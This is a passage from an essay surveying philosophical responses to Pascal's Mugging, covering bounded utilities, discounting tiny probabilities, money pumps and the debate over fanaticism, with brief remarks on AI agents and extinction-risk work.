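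Her most general objection concerns agents who add up everyone's well-being and then cap the total. Suppose one policy gives every person 10 units of well-being, and another gives everyone either 21 units or nothing, depending on a single coin flip. If 10 units each already brings the total close to the cap, the agent chooses the first policy, even though the second gives each person more in expectation (10.5 units). A strict total utilitarian has to object to this choice, though people who think caution is right when everyone's fate depends on one coin flip may not.

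### The one-bit utility function

One commenter on Muehlhauser's December 2011 draft defended the lowest possible bound, a one-bit utility function that labels each future either good (1) or bad (0). The agent would simulate a few hundred futures for each plan and pick the plan with the most 1s. A chess program built this way could only rate positions as likely wins or likely losses, so it would have to look further ahead to play well. But the design handles the Lifespan Dilemma. If dying within an hour counts as 0 and living at least a billion years counts as 1, the agent never accepts a bet that raises its chance of dying.

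Another reader objected that once such an agent had reached a good enough state, it would have no reason to improve things further unless doing so made that state safer. It might keep Earth as a nature preserve and consume the rest of the galaxy to protect it. The proponent replied that the labels apply to whole histories, not just to final states, so the designer could mark that history as bad.

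The proponent then admitted a different problem. Suppose the designer counts a future as good only if it ends in the Omega Point, a speculative final state of the universe proposed by the physicist Frank Tipler. The agent might consume the Moon for computing power, think for a while and find that its best plan has a 10⁻⁹⁹ chance of success. It would stake everything on that chance rather than settle for some other excellent future, because every other future has a utility of 0.

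A mugger could presumably exploit this agent by promising it the Omega Point. A cap on utility therefore protects an agent only if the agent has something else worth keeping. LessWrong's index of posts on *Pascal's Mugging* lists a December 2012 post about the mugging of agents with bounded utility functions.

An AI with unbounded utilities would not protect itself by adding a bound to its utility function. It would judge the change by its existing utilities, and by those, becoming an agent that ignores a chance to save 3↑↑↑↑3 lives would look like a terrible mistake. The designer would therefore have to include the bound from the start. The designer also cannot leave the agent with a small credence that its true utilities are unbounded, because the mugger could exploit it. One reply on LessWrong is that an agent unsure of its utilities can use the probability-weighted average of the candidate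 functions, as long as that average is bounded.

### Ignoring tiny probabilities

An agent that uses probability discounting leaves its utilities unchanged but treats any outcome less probable than a chosen threshold as impossible, then maximises expected utility over the rest. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in 1714 for the St. Petersburg game, in which a casino flips a coin until it lands heads and pays 2ⁿ dollars if that takes *n* flips. Each possible *n* adds 2⁻ⁿ × 2ⁿ = 1 dollar to the expected payout, so the total is infinite, although hardly anyone would pay much to play. The naturalist Buffon proposed a threshold of one in 10,000, which excludes every *n* above 13 and makes the game worth about $13.

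The philosopher Bradley Monton defends the rule in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). He argues that agents who maximise expected utility can be very likely to end up needlessly "poor and on death's door". According to Kosonen, Monton suggests a threshold of one in 2 quadrillion but thinks it can reasonably vary from person to person.

Kaj Sotala wanted a less arbitrary reason for ignoring the mugger. In *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* (2015), he argues that expected value is a good guide because people make many bets and their results tend towards the average. Suppose someone offers a 10⁻²¹ chance of 10¹⁰⁰ happy lives. A person who accepted such a deal every second for 60 years would make about 1.9 billion deals, and the chance that none paid off would be 0.999999999998, so their results would almost certainly fall far short of the average. Sotala therefore proposes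 ignoring a probability if, over all the deals of that kind one could make in a lifetime, the expected number of successes is below one.

Sotala's example is a world that lasts 1,000 units of time. Action A takes 1 unit, succeeds a third of the time and has an expected utility of 2. Action C takes 5 units, succeeds one time in 100 and has an expected utility of 20. Action B takes 3 units and has an astronomical expected utility, but succeeds only once in 100 trillion attempts. Always choosing B gives about 3 × 10⁻¹² expected successes, so he counts it as worth nothing. Always choosing C gives two expected successes and is worth 4,000, compared with 2,000 for always choosing A, so C is the best choice.

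Sotala realised that a cutoff of one success per lifetime was probably too high, because it would imply that people shouldn't wear seat belts. He could lower it, but he had no principled way to choose a new figure. One reader objected that for somebody who lives 80 years, a near-infinite disaster that happens every 79.99 years would dominate their life, while one that happens every 80.01 years wouldn't matter. Smoothing the cutoff doesn't help much, since a large enough disaster still dominates until its weight reaches zero. *Unbounded linear utility functions?*, written in response to the proposal, argues that bounded utilities make such extreme measures unnecessary.

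### The threshold and what it applies to

Historical attempts to justify a threshold relied on what people ignore in daily life. Kosonen reports that Buffon chose one in 10,000 because it was the chance of a 56-year-old man dying on a given day. Condorcet chose one in 144,768, the difference between the daily risks of death for men of 47 and 37. But the fact that people ignore such small risks doesn't explain why a rational agent should.

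Even Monton's much lower threshold, one in 2 quadrillion, barely protects Bostrom's Pascal. Pascal gives the mugger's promise a probability of 10⁻¹⁶, which is below the threshold, so he keeps his wallet. But he gives the mugger's powers a probability of 10⁻¹⁵, which is above it. If he had given the promise the same probability, he would have paid. Kosonen points out more generally that an agent with unbounded utilities will still give up any certain good for some enormous payoff whose probability is just above the threshold. A vague threshold might make the boundary less jarring, but it wouldn't prevent these choices.

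The agent also has to decide what to count as one possibility. A 1-in-100 risk of extinction per century is about a 1-in-5-billion risk per minute. If the threshold is one in a billion, the agent counts the risk when it considers the whole century but ignores it when it considers each minute separately.

*How to discount small probabilities* (Pruss 2022) gives a case in which every outcome is too unlikely to count. Suppose an agent ignores any outcome with a probability below one in 10,000, and a machine picks a whole number from −1 to 20,000 at random and pays that many dollars. The average payout is almost $10,000, and the worst result is losing a dollar. But each number has a probability of one in 20,002, so the agent ignores all of them.

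One proposed solution treats outcomes with the same utility as a single outcome. This helps with many ways of dividing up a risk, but not with Pruss's game, where every payout is different. Kosonen discusses a better version, Tail Discounting, which ranks the outcomes from best to worst and ignores a small slice at each end. In Pruss's game, it would ignore only a few of the best and worst outcomes.

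Discounting can also affect decisions unrelated to the mugger. Barrington (2022) notes in *Deontological decision theory* that an agent that excludes a state of the world will refuse any bet on that state, however good the odds. It would also neglect small risks that it takes many times. A commenter on Sotala's post proposed an "Inverse Lottery", in which 9,999 of 10,000 people receive a dollar and one, chosen at random, pays $20,000. Anyone who ignores a 1-in-10,000 chance will play, even though the group loses $10,001 overall.

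Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* offers a different justification, arguing that evidence is often too coarse to settle the probability of a very unlikely outcome, and that this sometimes gives people good reason to round the probability down to zero. On this view, a known one-in-100-million chance of winning a lottery can count, while the chance that a stranger has magical powers does not. That matches most people's intuitions better than a universal threshold does. But some dangers are hard to study, and an agent that rounded all their probabilities down to zero would systematically neglect them.

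### Money pumps

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it paying for something it could have had for free. Kosonen thinks money pumps may be the hardest problem for every version of probability discounting, including Tail Discounting. The problem arises because a probability below the threshold can rise above it after the agent learns something.

She gives a lottery example for a related rule, that agents ignore whatever they know won't happen, but the example also works for a numerical threshold. Suppose the threshold is one in a million. Ticket A pays $1 billion for matching all seven numbers, a one in 10 million chance. Ticket B pays $1,000 for matching at least five, a one in 10,000 chance. The agent holds B and will be able to swap it for A if five numbers match.

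At the start, A is worthless to the agent and B is worth 10 cents. But if the agent matches five numbers, its chance of matching all seven rises to one in 1,000, which makes A worth $1 million, so it will swap B for A. The agent can foresee this at the start, when planning to swap is equivalent to holding A and therefore worthless to it. So it will pay a cent to prevent anyone from offering the swap, even though it could keep B for free by refusing the offer.

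An agent could avoid this by making a plan and sticking to it. It would then have to turn down the swap after matching five numbers, even though A looks a thousand times more valuable than B. Designers might be able to build an AI that keeps to its plans, but they would have to explain why it should follow a plan it now considers a mistake. McGee's bets show that unbounded expected-utility maximisers can be exploited too, although only by someone with infinitely many bets to offer.

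### Seat belts, votes and extinction risk

These repairs could have serious practical consequences. Some people devote money or careers to projects with a small chance of preventing human extinction, and a threshold or ceiling that rules out the mugger might rule out those projects too. Daniel Kokotajlo argues that it is hard to find a well-motivated rule that excludes both without also excluding ordinary precautions.

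He compares AI safety work to wearing a seat belt and voting. Wearing a seat belt on a 100-mile drive has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of saving the driver's life, and a vote in a US presidential election may have something like a one-in-10-million chance of deciding it. If one person's work on AI safety has a comparable chance of preventing a catastrophe, a probability threshold that excludes the work will probably exclude the vote too. A bounded utility function has a similar problem. For the bound to undermine work on extinction but not voting, utility would have to rise steadily with the number of people affected, up to about the present population of Earth, and then flatten abruptly, which would be suspiciously convenient.

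*Some thoughts on fanaticism* disputes the seat-belt comparison. People wear seat belts to reduce their overall risk of dying on the road, not the risk on a single trip. For someone who drives 10,000 miles a year, a one-in-a-million chance per 100 miles that the belt saves their life adds up to one in 10,000 per year and about one in 200 over fifty years. So wearing a seat belt is sensible, but it doesn't follow that people should make large sacrifices for a single one-in-a-million chance.

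This is a good objection, but defenders of work on extinction risk can add up probabilities too. Kosonen imagines an asteroid heading for Earth and many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of stopping it. If every operator ignores that chance, the asteroid will almost certainly hit, but if enough of them try, they will probably stop it. An agent that discounts probabilities therefore has to consider what the whole group can achieve, which means its duty can depend on distant strangers whose efforts it doesn't affect. Kosonen accepts that this is awkward, and concludes that discounting doesn't undermine the case for prioritizing the far future, though it may change which projects deserve attention.

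Yudkowsky rejects the idea that work on Friendly AI relies on multiplying tiny probabilities by vast stakes. He thinks the work should be judged by whether the whole effort has a serious chance of success. If it does, each extra dollar will add only a little to that chance, as in any large project. If it doesn't, people should look for something with a better chance of affecting the same future. The comparison with Pascal would be fair only if every route to a good outcome were extremely unlikely to work.

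Much of the dispute is therefore a factual one about how likely such work is to succeed. A reader of Kokotajlo's argument imagined humanity spending $70 billion on extinction risk over 20 years, enough for 10 million grants of $7,000. If each grant independently had a one-in-10-million chance of preventing extinction, the programme would have about a 63% chance of at least one success. If each had a one-in-a-trillion chance, the programme's chance would be only about one in 100,000, which is below Buffon's threshold but just above Condorcet's.

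## Is it irrational to refuse long shots with enormous payoffs?

An agent that caps its utilities or ignores probabilities below some threshold turns down some long shots, however large the prize. Several philosophers have argued that refusing them is a worse mistake than paying the mugger. Others have shown that always accepting such bets when the prize is large enough violates principles that are just as hard to give up.

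### Fanaticism

Fanaticism is the view that for any sure finite good and any probability above zero, some finite payoff at that probability is better than the sure good. An agent that maximises expected utility has to accept fanaticism unless its utility function has an upper bound. If the sure good is worth *v* utils and the probability is *p*, any payoff worth more than *v*/*p* has a higher expected utility, and an unbounded function always includes such a payoff. For example, a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of more than 10¹⁰⁹ utils has a higher expected utility than a billion utils for certain.

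Other decision theories lead to fanaticism too. In Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, a cautious agent shrinks the probabilities of good outcomes before multiplying them by utilities. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) point out in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that if utilities are unbounded, a large enough prize still outweighs this reduction. Suppose Bostrom's Pascal squares his probabilities. His probability of 10⁻¹⁶ then counts as 10⁻³², and the mugger has to promise more than 10³² happy days instead of 10¹⁶.

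A fanatic can refuse some muggers, because fanaticism concerns cases where the probability stays fixed while the prize grows. Pascal gave the same probability to every promise the mugger might make, so he would pay if he were a fanatic. An agent with a leverage penalty can be a fanatic and still refuse, because the probability it assigns to a promise falls as the promised payoff grows.

### Fifty thousand small steps

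Yudkowsky's Lifespan Dilemma, based on an argument by Wei Dai, reaches a fanatical conclusion gradually. An agent that will probably live for 10 to the power of 10¹⁰ years can swap this for a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of living unimaginably longer, dying otherwise. LessWrong's *Lifespan Dilemma* explains that if the promised lifespan is long enough, the swap can be split into a long chain of smaller ones that each look attractive, even though refusing the whole swap seems sensible. If each small swap lowered the chance of survival by a millionth of its current value, about 2.3 billion of them would take the agent from near certainty to 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

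Beckstead and Thomas tell a similar story about a dying person to whom God gives a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth 10 years that works with probability 0.999, then for one worth 100 years that works with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999, so it multiplies the expected years by 9.99. After 50,000 swaps, the person holds a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that has about 2 chances in 10²² of working, so they will almost certainly die that night.

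Someone who endorses every swap has to accept fanaticism, which Beckstead and Thomas call "recklessness". Someone who refuses a swap is "timid" in their terms, because at some point no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for a slightly lower chance of winning it. The remaining possibility is that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is no better than the first. This means giving up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Beckstead and Thomas mostly leave that option for others to explore, though they think their paradox could reasonably make people more confident in it. One apparent drawback is that someone who preferred each ticket to the one before, but the first to the last, might make all 50,000 swaps, pay to get the first ticket back, and start again.

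Timidity can look like prudence when the agent already has something enormous to lose, so Beckstead and Thomas consider a raffle with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. Suppose the organisers change it so that a win saves 10,000 lives 99 times in 100, and 999 lives the other time. That is surely an improvement. The next change makes the numbers 100,000 and 998, and so on. After 1,000 changes, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise saves no one. Anyone who still prefers the original raffle has to object to at least one of the changes. Yet each change saves only one fewer life in an outcome with a probability of 0.1%, and saves ten times as many people in an outcome 99 times as likely.

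A defender of bounded utilities can reply that once the larger number of lives brings utility near its ceiling, multiplying that number by ten adds almost nothing. This reply is consistent, but it means giving more weight to one life in the unlikely outcome than to any number of extra lives in the likelier one. The problem is worse with threats. An agent whose utility has a floor hardly distinguishes between 10¹⁰ and 10⁸⁰ years of misery, so it may prefer a 50% chance of 10⁸⁰ years to a 50.1% chance of 10¹⁰.

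### Ancient Egypt and the Indus Valley

Hayden Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* argues that we should accept fanaticism. In its main example, a donor can spend $2,000 on bednets and save one life for certain, or fund speculative research with a tiny chance of creating infinitely many blissful lives. Wilkinson doesn't put much weight on the intuition that the bednets are better, because people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as with a rate of 1 in a million.

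Wilkinson thinks the stepwise argument is good, but that someone can resist it by denying that a large enough payoff always makes up for a small loss of probability. He therefore adds a premise called Scale Independence, that multiplying every payoff by the same positive number shouldn't change which option is better. An agent with capped utility can violate this premise. Suppose its utility is capped at a million, and each of the first few happy days is worth about 1 util. A one-in-a-million chance of a vast number of happy days is then worth almost 1 util, so the agent prefers it to half a happy day for certain. If every payoff is four times as large, the chance is still worth almost 1 util, so the agent prefers the certain two days.

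An agent can avoid this by discounting small probabilities instead, but then it becomes extremely sensitive to tiny differences in probability. It would rather save one life with a probability just above its threshold than 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below it. The second objection seems more damaging, since people who favour a bound already think that scale should matter when an agent takes risks. Wilkinson answers that each additional life adds the same moral value as the last, so a theory of risk should not treat large totals differently.

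His next premise, Background Independence, is that adding the same fixed amount of value to every outcome shouldn't change the agent's ranking either. If an agent applies a bounded utility function to the total value of the world, the happiness of people in ancient Egypt affects how close its utility is to the bound. The agent may therefore need to study Egyptology before it can decide whether to take a gamble today, even though nothing it does will affect the ancient Egyptians.

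Discounting small probabilities needn't violate Background Independence, because adding a fixed amount to every outcome leaves the probabilities unchanged. Wilkinson has another argument, based on stochastic dominance, that applies to agents that satisfy the principle but reject fanaticism. One option stochastically dominates another if, for any level of value, it is at least as likely to reach that level, and for some levels it is more likely to. For example, equal chances of saving 0, 1 or 2 lives dominate equal chances of saving 0 or 1. Almost everyone agrees that a dominant option is better.

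A one-in-a-billion chance of saving a vast number of lives doesn't dominate saving one life for certain, since the certain option is likelier to save at least one. The philosopher Christian Tarsney found that the gamble can dominate once the agent includes its uncertainty about the rest of the world. For any target for the world's total value, saving one life for certain makes the difference only if the total would otherwise fall short by one life or less. The gamble makes the difference in one in a billion of all the cases where the total would fall short, provided the prize is large enough. If the agent's uncertainty is spread widely enough, the gamble is likelier to make the difference for every target, so it dominates. A Cauchy distribution, which is a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, works if its scale is at least the value of the certain option divided by the gamble's probability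 of success, which here is a billion lives.

Wilkinson imagines that this uncertainty concerns the ancient Indus Valley, which archaeologists know less about than Egypt. A non-fanatic who accepts stochastic dominance must then say that the gamble is better. But if years of research revealed exactly how much value the Indus Valley contained, Background Independence would imply that the gamble was no better. The non-fanatic knows in advance that any finding would lead to this conclusion, yet can't adopt it now. Wilkinson thinks this is more absurd than fanaticism.

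The example is artificial, because a civilisation that lasted about 2,000 years couldn't have contained the unlimited amounts of happiness and misery that a Cauchy distribution allows. Wilkinson admits that what we know about ancient Egypt may rule out such a distribution. The argument is stronger if the uncertainty is about the whole universe.

### Gambles that are better than every prize

Fanatics have a similar problem with the St Petersburg game. If its prizes are in utils instead of dollars, its expected utility is infinite, so an agent with unbounded utilities prefers playing the game to receiving any prize it could win. Suppose the agent has a ticket for one game and somebody else has a ticket for another, independent game. The two tickets are equally good before anyone flips a coin, but whatever the other ticket wins, the agent would rather keep its own unplayed ticket than take the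 winnings.

Beckstead and Thomas show that fanatics face this problem even if they reject expected utility theory. Fanaticism implies that a 1/2 chance of some large enough prize is better than a starting prize for certain, that a 1/4 chance of an even larger prize is better than the first large prize for certain, and so on, with the probability halving each time. A gamble that offers all these chances at once is at least as good as any one of them alone, so it is better than every prize it can pay. But if A is better than B whenever A is better than every possible outcome of B, then this gamble is better than itself. The fanatic has to give up either that principle or the claim that the combined gamble is at least as good as each chance alone.

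A fanatic also prefers any chance of an infinite payoff to any finite payoff, since an infinite payoff is better than whatever finite prize would have made the gamble worth taking. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a far-future civilisation that is almost certain, correctly, that infinite value is impossible. If its members were fanatics, they would probably devote nearly all their resources to looking for infinite value instead of building a utopia. For now, the practical difference may be small, because helping civilisation survive and flourish is a good way to pursue either goal. But a fanatic's main reason for avoiding lung cancer might be the hope of living until somebody discovers how to provide infinite happiness.

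Paul Christiano (2022), in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, derives a contradiction without assuming a utility function or even transitivity. His argument uses a lottery with prizes worth 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, each more than twice as good as the last. The lottery gives a 1/2 chance of nothing, a 1/4 chance of the first prize, a 1/8 chance of the second, and so on. Replacing each prize with a coin flip between nothing and the next prize is an improvement, and so is replacing "nothing" with a coin flip between nothing and the first prize. But after all these replacements, every outcome has the same chance as before, so the lottery would have to be better than itself.

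Three principles conflict here:

- Some endless series of outcomes keeps getting more than twice as good.
- Improving every part of a lottery improves the whole, even if it has infinitely many parts.
- Nothing is better than itself.

Christiano thinks that giving up the first is by far the easiest solution, but doubts that people can choose their preferences for convenience. Yudkowsky had made the same point against McGee's betting argument, writing that "the utility function is not up for grabs". Christiano suspects that someone who really has unbounded utilities should stop using probabilities to represent uncertainty.

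Several commenters preferred to reject the second principle for infinite lotteries. They argued that unbounded utilities cause no trouble if the agent's probabilities for extreme outcomes fall fast enough, and that nobody has to believe a St Petersburg lottery is possible. Christiano replied that his actual uncertainty about how many happy people exist already seems to behave like such a lottery. If he is right, an agent can't avoid the problem by declining to play strange games. Whether he is right depends on the agent's prior, so the commenters' solution needs something like a leverage penalty and has the same difficulties.

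### The same principles against fanaticism

In *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, Jeffrey Sanford Russell (2021) shows that the principles behind two of the main arguments for fanaticism can also count against it. The first argument comes from Beckstead and Thomas. Suppose a distant galaxy contains *n* happy lives if some event happens, and none otherwise. Someone here can choose between creating a trillion times *n* lives if that event happens and creating *n* lives if a different event happens that is a trillion times less likely. The first option is obviously better. But across the whole universe, it gives a slightly lower chance of a far larger population, so for some numbers a timid agent won't prefer it.

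This assumes that what happens in a galaxy nobody can affect shouldn't change which option is better. Russell calls the general principle Separability and shows that it conflicts with stochastic dominance if only the number of happy lives matters. He compares three lotteries. W creates 2ⁿ happy lives, where *n* is the number of coin flips it takes to get heads. X and Y also depend on a bonus coin. If the bonus coin lands heads, X creates one life and Y creates 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1. If it lands tails, X creates 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 and Y creates one.

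| Bonus coin | First head | W | X | Y | X + Y | W + W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Flip 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heads | Flip 2 | 4 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Tails | Flip 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Tails | Flip 2 | 4 | 7 | 1 | 8 | 8 |

X has a 1/2 chance of creating 1 life, a 1/4 chance of 3 and a 1/8 chance of 7, while W has the same chances of 2, 4 and 8. So W dominates X and, for the same reason, Y. By Separability, W here and W in the distant galaxy should be better than X here and Y there. But the two combinations create the same number of lives however the coins land.

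The argument for fanaticism still works if Separability applies only to gambles with finitely many outcomes. Russell isn't sure what would justify that restriction, since the idea that unaffected galaxies are irrelevant seems to apply equally to infinite gambles. One could also keep Separability by capping the value of each region separately. Extra lives in a distant galaxy would then eventually stop making up for losses here, and fanaticism would be false.

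Russell's reply to the Indus Valley argument is simpler. Wilkinson relies on the principle that if an agent won't think A better than B whatever it learns, it shouldn't think so now. Suppose a fanatic can choose between two independent St Petersburg gambles, and the second has slightly better prizes. The second dominates the first, so it is better. But whatever prize the fanatic learns the second gamble pays, it will be finite, and so no better than playing the first. The fanatic therefore makes the same kind of judgement that Wilkinson found absurd in non-fanatics.

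A weaker version of Wilkinson's idea, which applies only when the agent might learn one of finitely many things, is compatible with fanaticism. Russell proves that this version, combined with Background Independence, stochastic dominance and some further assumptions, implies fanaticism about either gains or losses. A utility function of −2⁻ⁿ for *n* happy lives shows why losses matter. It never rises above zero, and adding the same number of lives to every outcome doesn't change the agent's ranking. But if negative numbers stand for miserable lives, the function has no lower bound. The agent would rather create one miserable life for certain than take a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of creating 54 miserable lives. The agent is therefore safe from Bostrom's mugger, who offers rewards, but not from Yudkowsky's, who makes threats.

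Russell doesn't know whether fanaticism is true and thinks confidence would be premature. That seems right about these two arguments, though his results weaken the claim that only fanatics can have simple, general principles. Wilkinson (2023), in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, argues that the premises of an Egyptology argument can be defended against Russell's objections and similar ones from Zachary Goodsell.

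An agent can't easily stay neutral in the meantime. Suppose it treats uncertainty about what is valuable like any other uncertainty, maximises expected utility, and accepts any judgement shared by all the theories it takes seriously. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi implies that its utility function must be a weighted sum of those theories' utility functions. If one of them is unbounded, the sum is unbounded too, however small the weight. As Beckstead and Thomas point out, any credence in a fanatical theory then makes the agent a fanatic. The agent could avoid this by following only the theory it finds most credible, but it would then ignore every other theory, even one that was nearly as plausible.

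### Relying on dominance alone

Tarsney proposes making stochastic dominance the only requirement on choices under risk. An agent must take an option that dominates the alternatives, but otherwise it may choose either way. Without background uncertainty, this is extremely permissive. The agent could save one life for certain instead of taking a 99% chance of saving a million, because the gamble might save nobody. But if the agent's uncertainty about the rest of the world follows a Cauchy distribution with a scale of just over one life, the gamble dominates and the agent must take it.

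Tarsney argues that real agents are far more uncertain than that, partly because nobody knows how many inhabited planets the universe contains. According to Wilkinson, Tarsney thinks this uncertainty is enough to require agents to take many gambles with a one-in-a-billion chance of paying off, and probably some with much lower chances.

Whether Bostrom's Pascal may refuse the mugger therefore depends on whose happiness he counts. His wallet is worth one happy day to him, and he gives the promise a probability of 10⁻¹⁶. He would have to pay for a large enough promise if his uncertainty were Cauchy-shaped with a scale of 10¹⁶ happy days. If he cares only about his own life, his uncertainty is far narrower than that and he may keep the wallet, but if he cares about everyone, his uncertainty about the universe could easily be that wide.

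The dominance argument depends on the shape of Pascal's uncertainty about the universe's total value, as well as its width. It works only if he thinks the universe could be arbitrarily bad. If he were sure that the total couldn't fall below some minimum, he could always refuse to pay, because keeping his wallet would guarantee a slightly higher minimum.

Yudkowsky's AI would usually have more freedom to refuse. If it gives the mugger's story a probability of 10⁻³⁰¹ and five dollars is worth a billionth of a life, the same calculation requires uncertainty on a scale of 10²⁹² lives. With less than that, the AI may well be free to refuse. But Russell calls Tarsney's rejection of fanaticism "half-hearted", because whenever dominance doesn't require an agent to take a long shot, it doesn't forbid taking it either. In that case, an AI that handed over the five dollars would be just as rational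 as one that refused.
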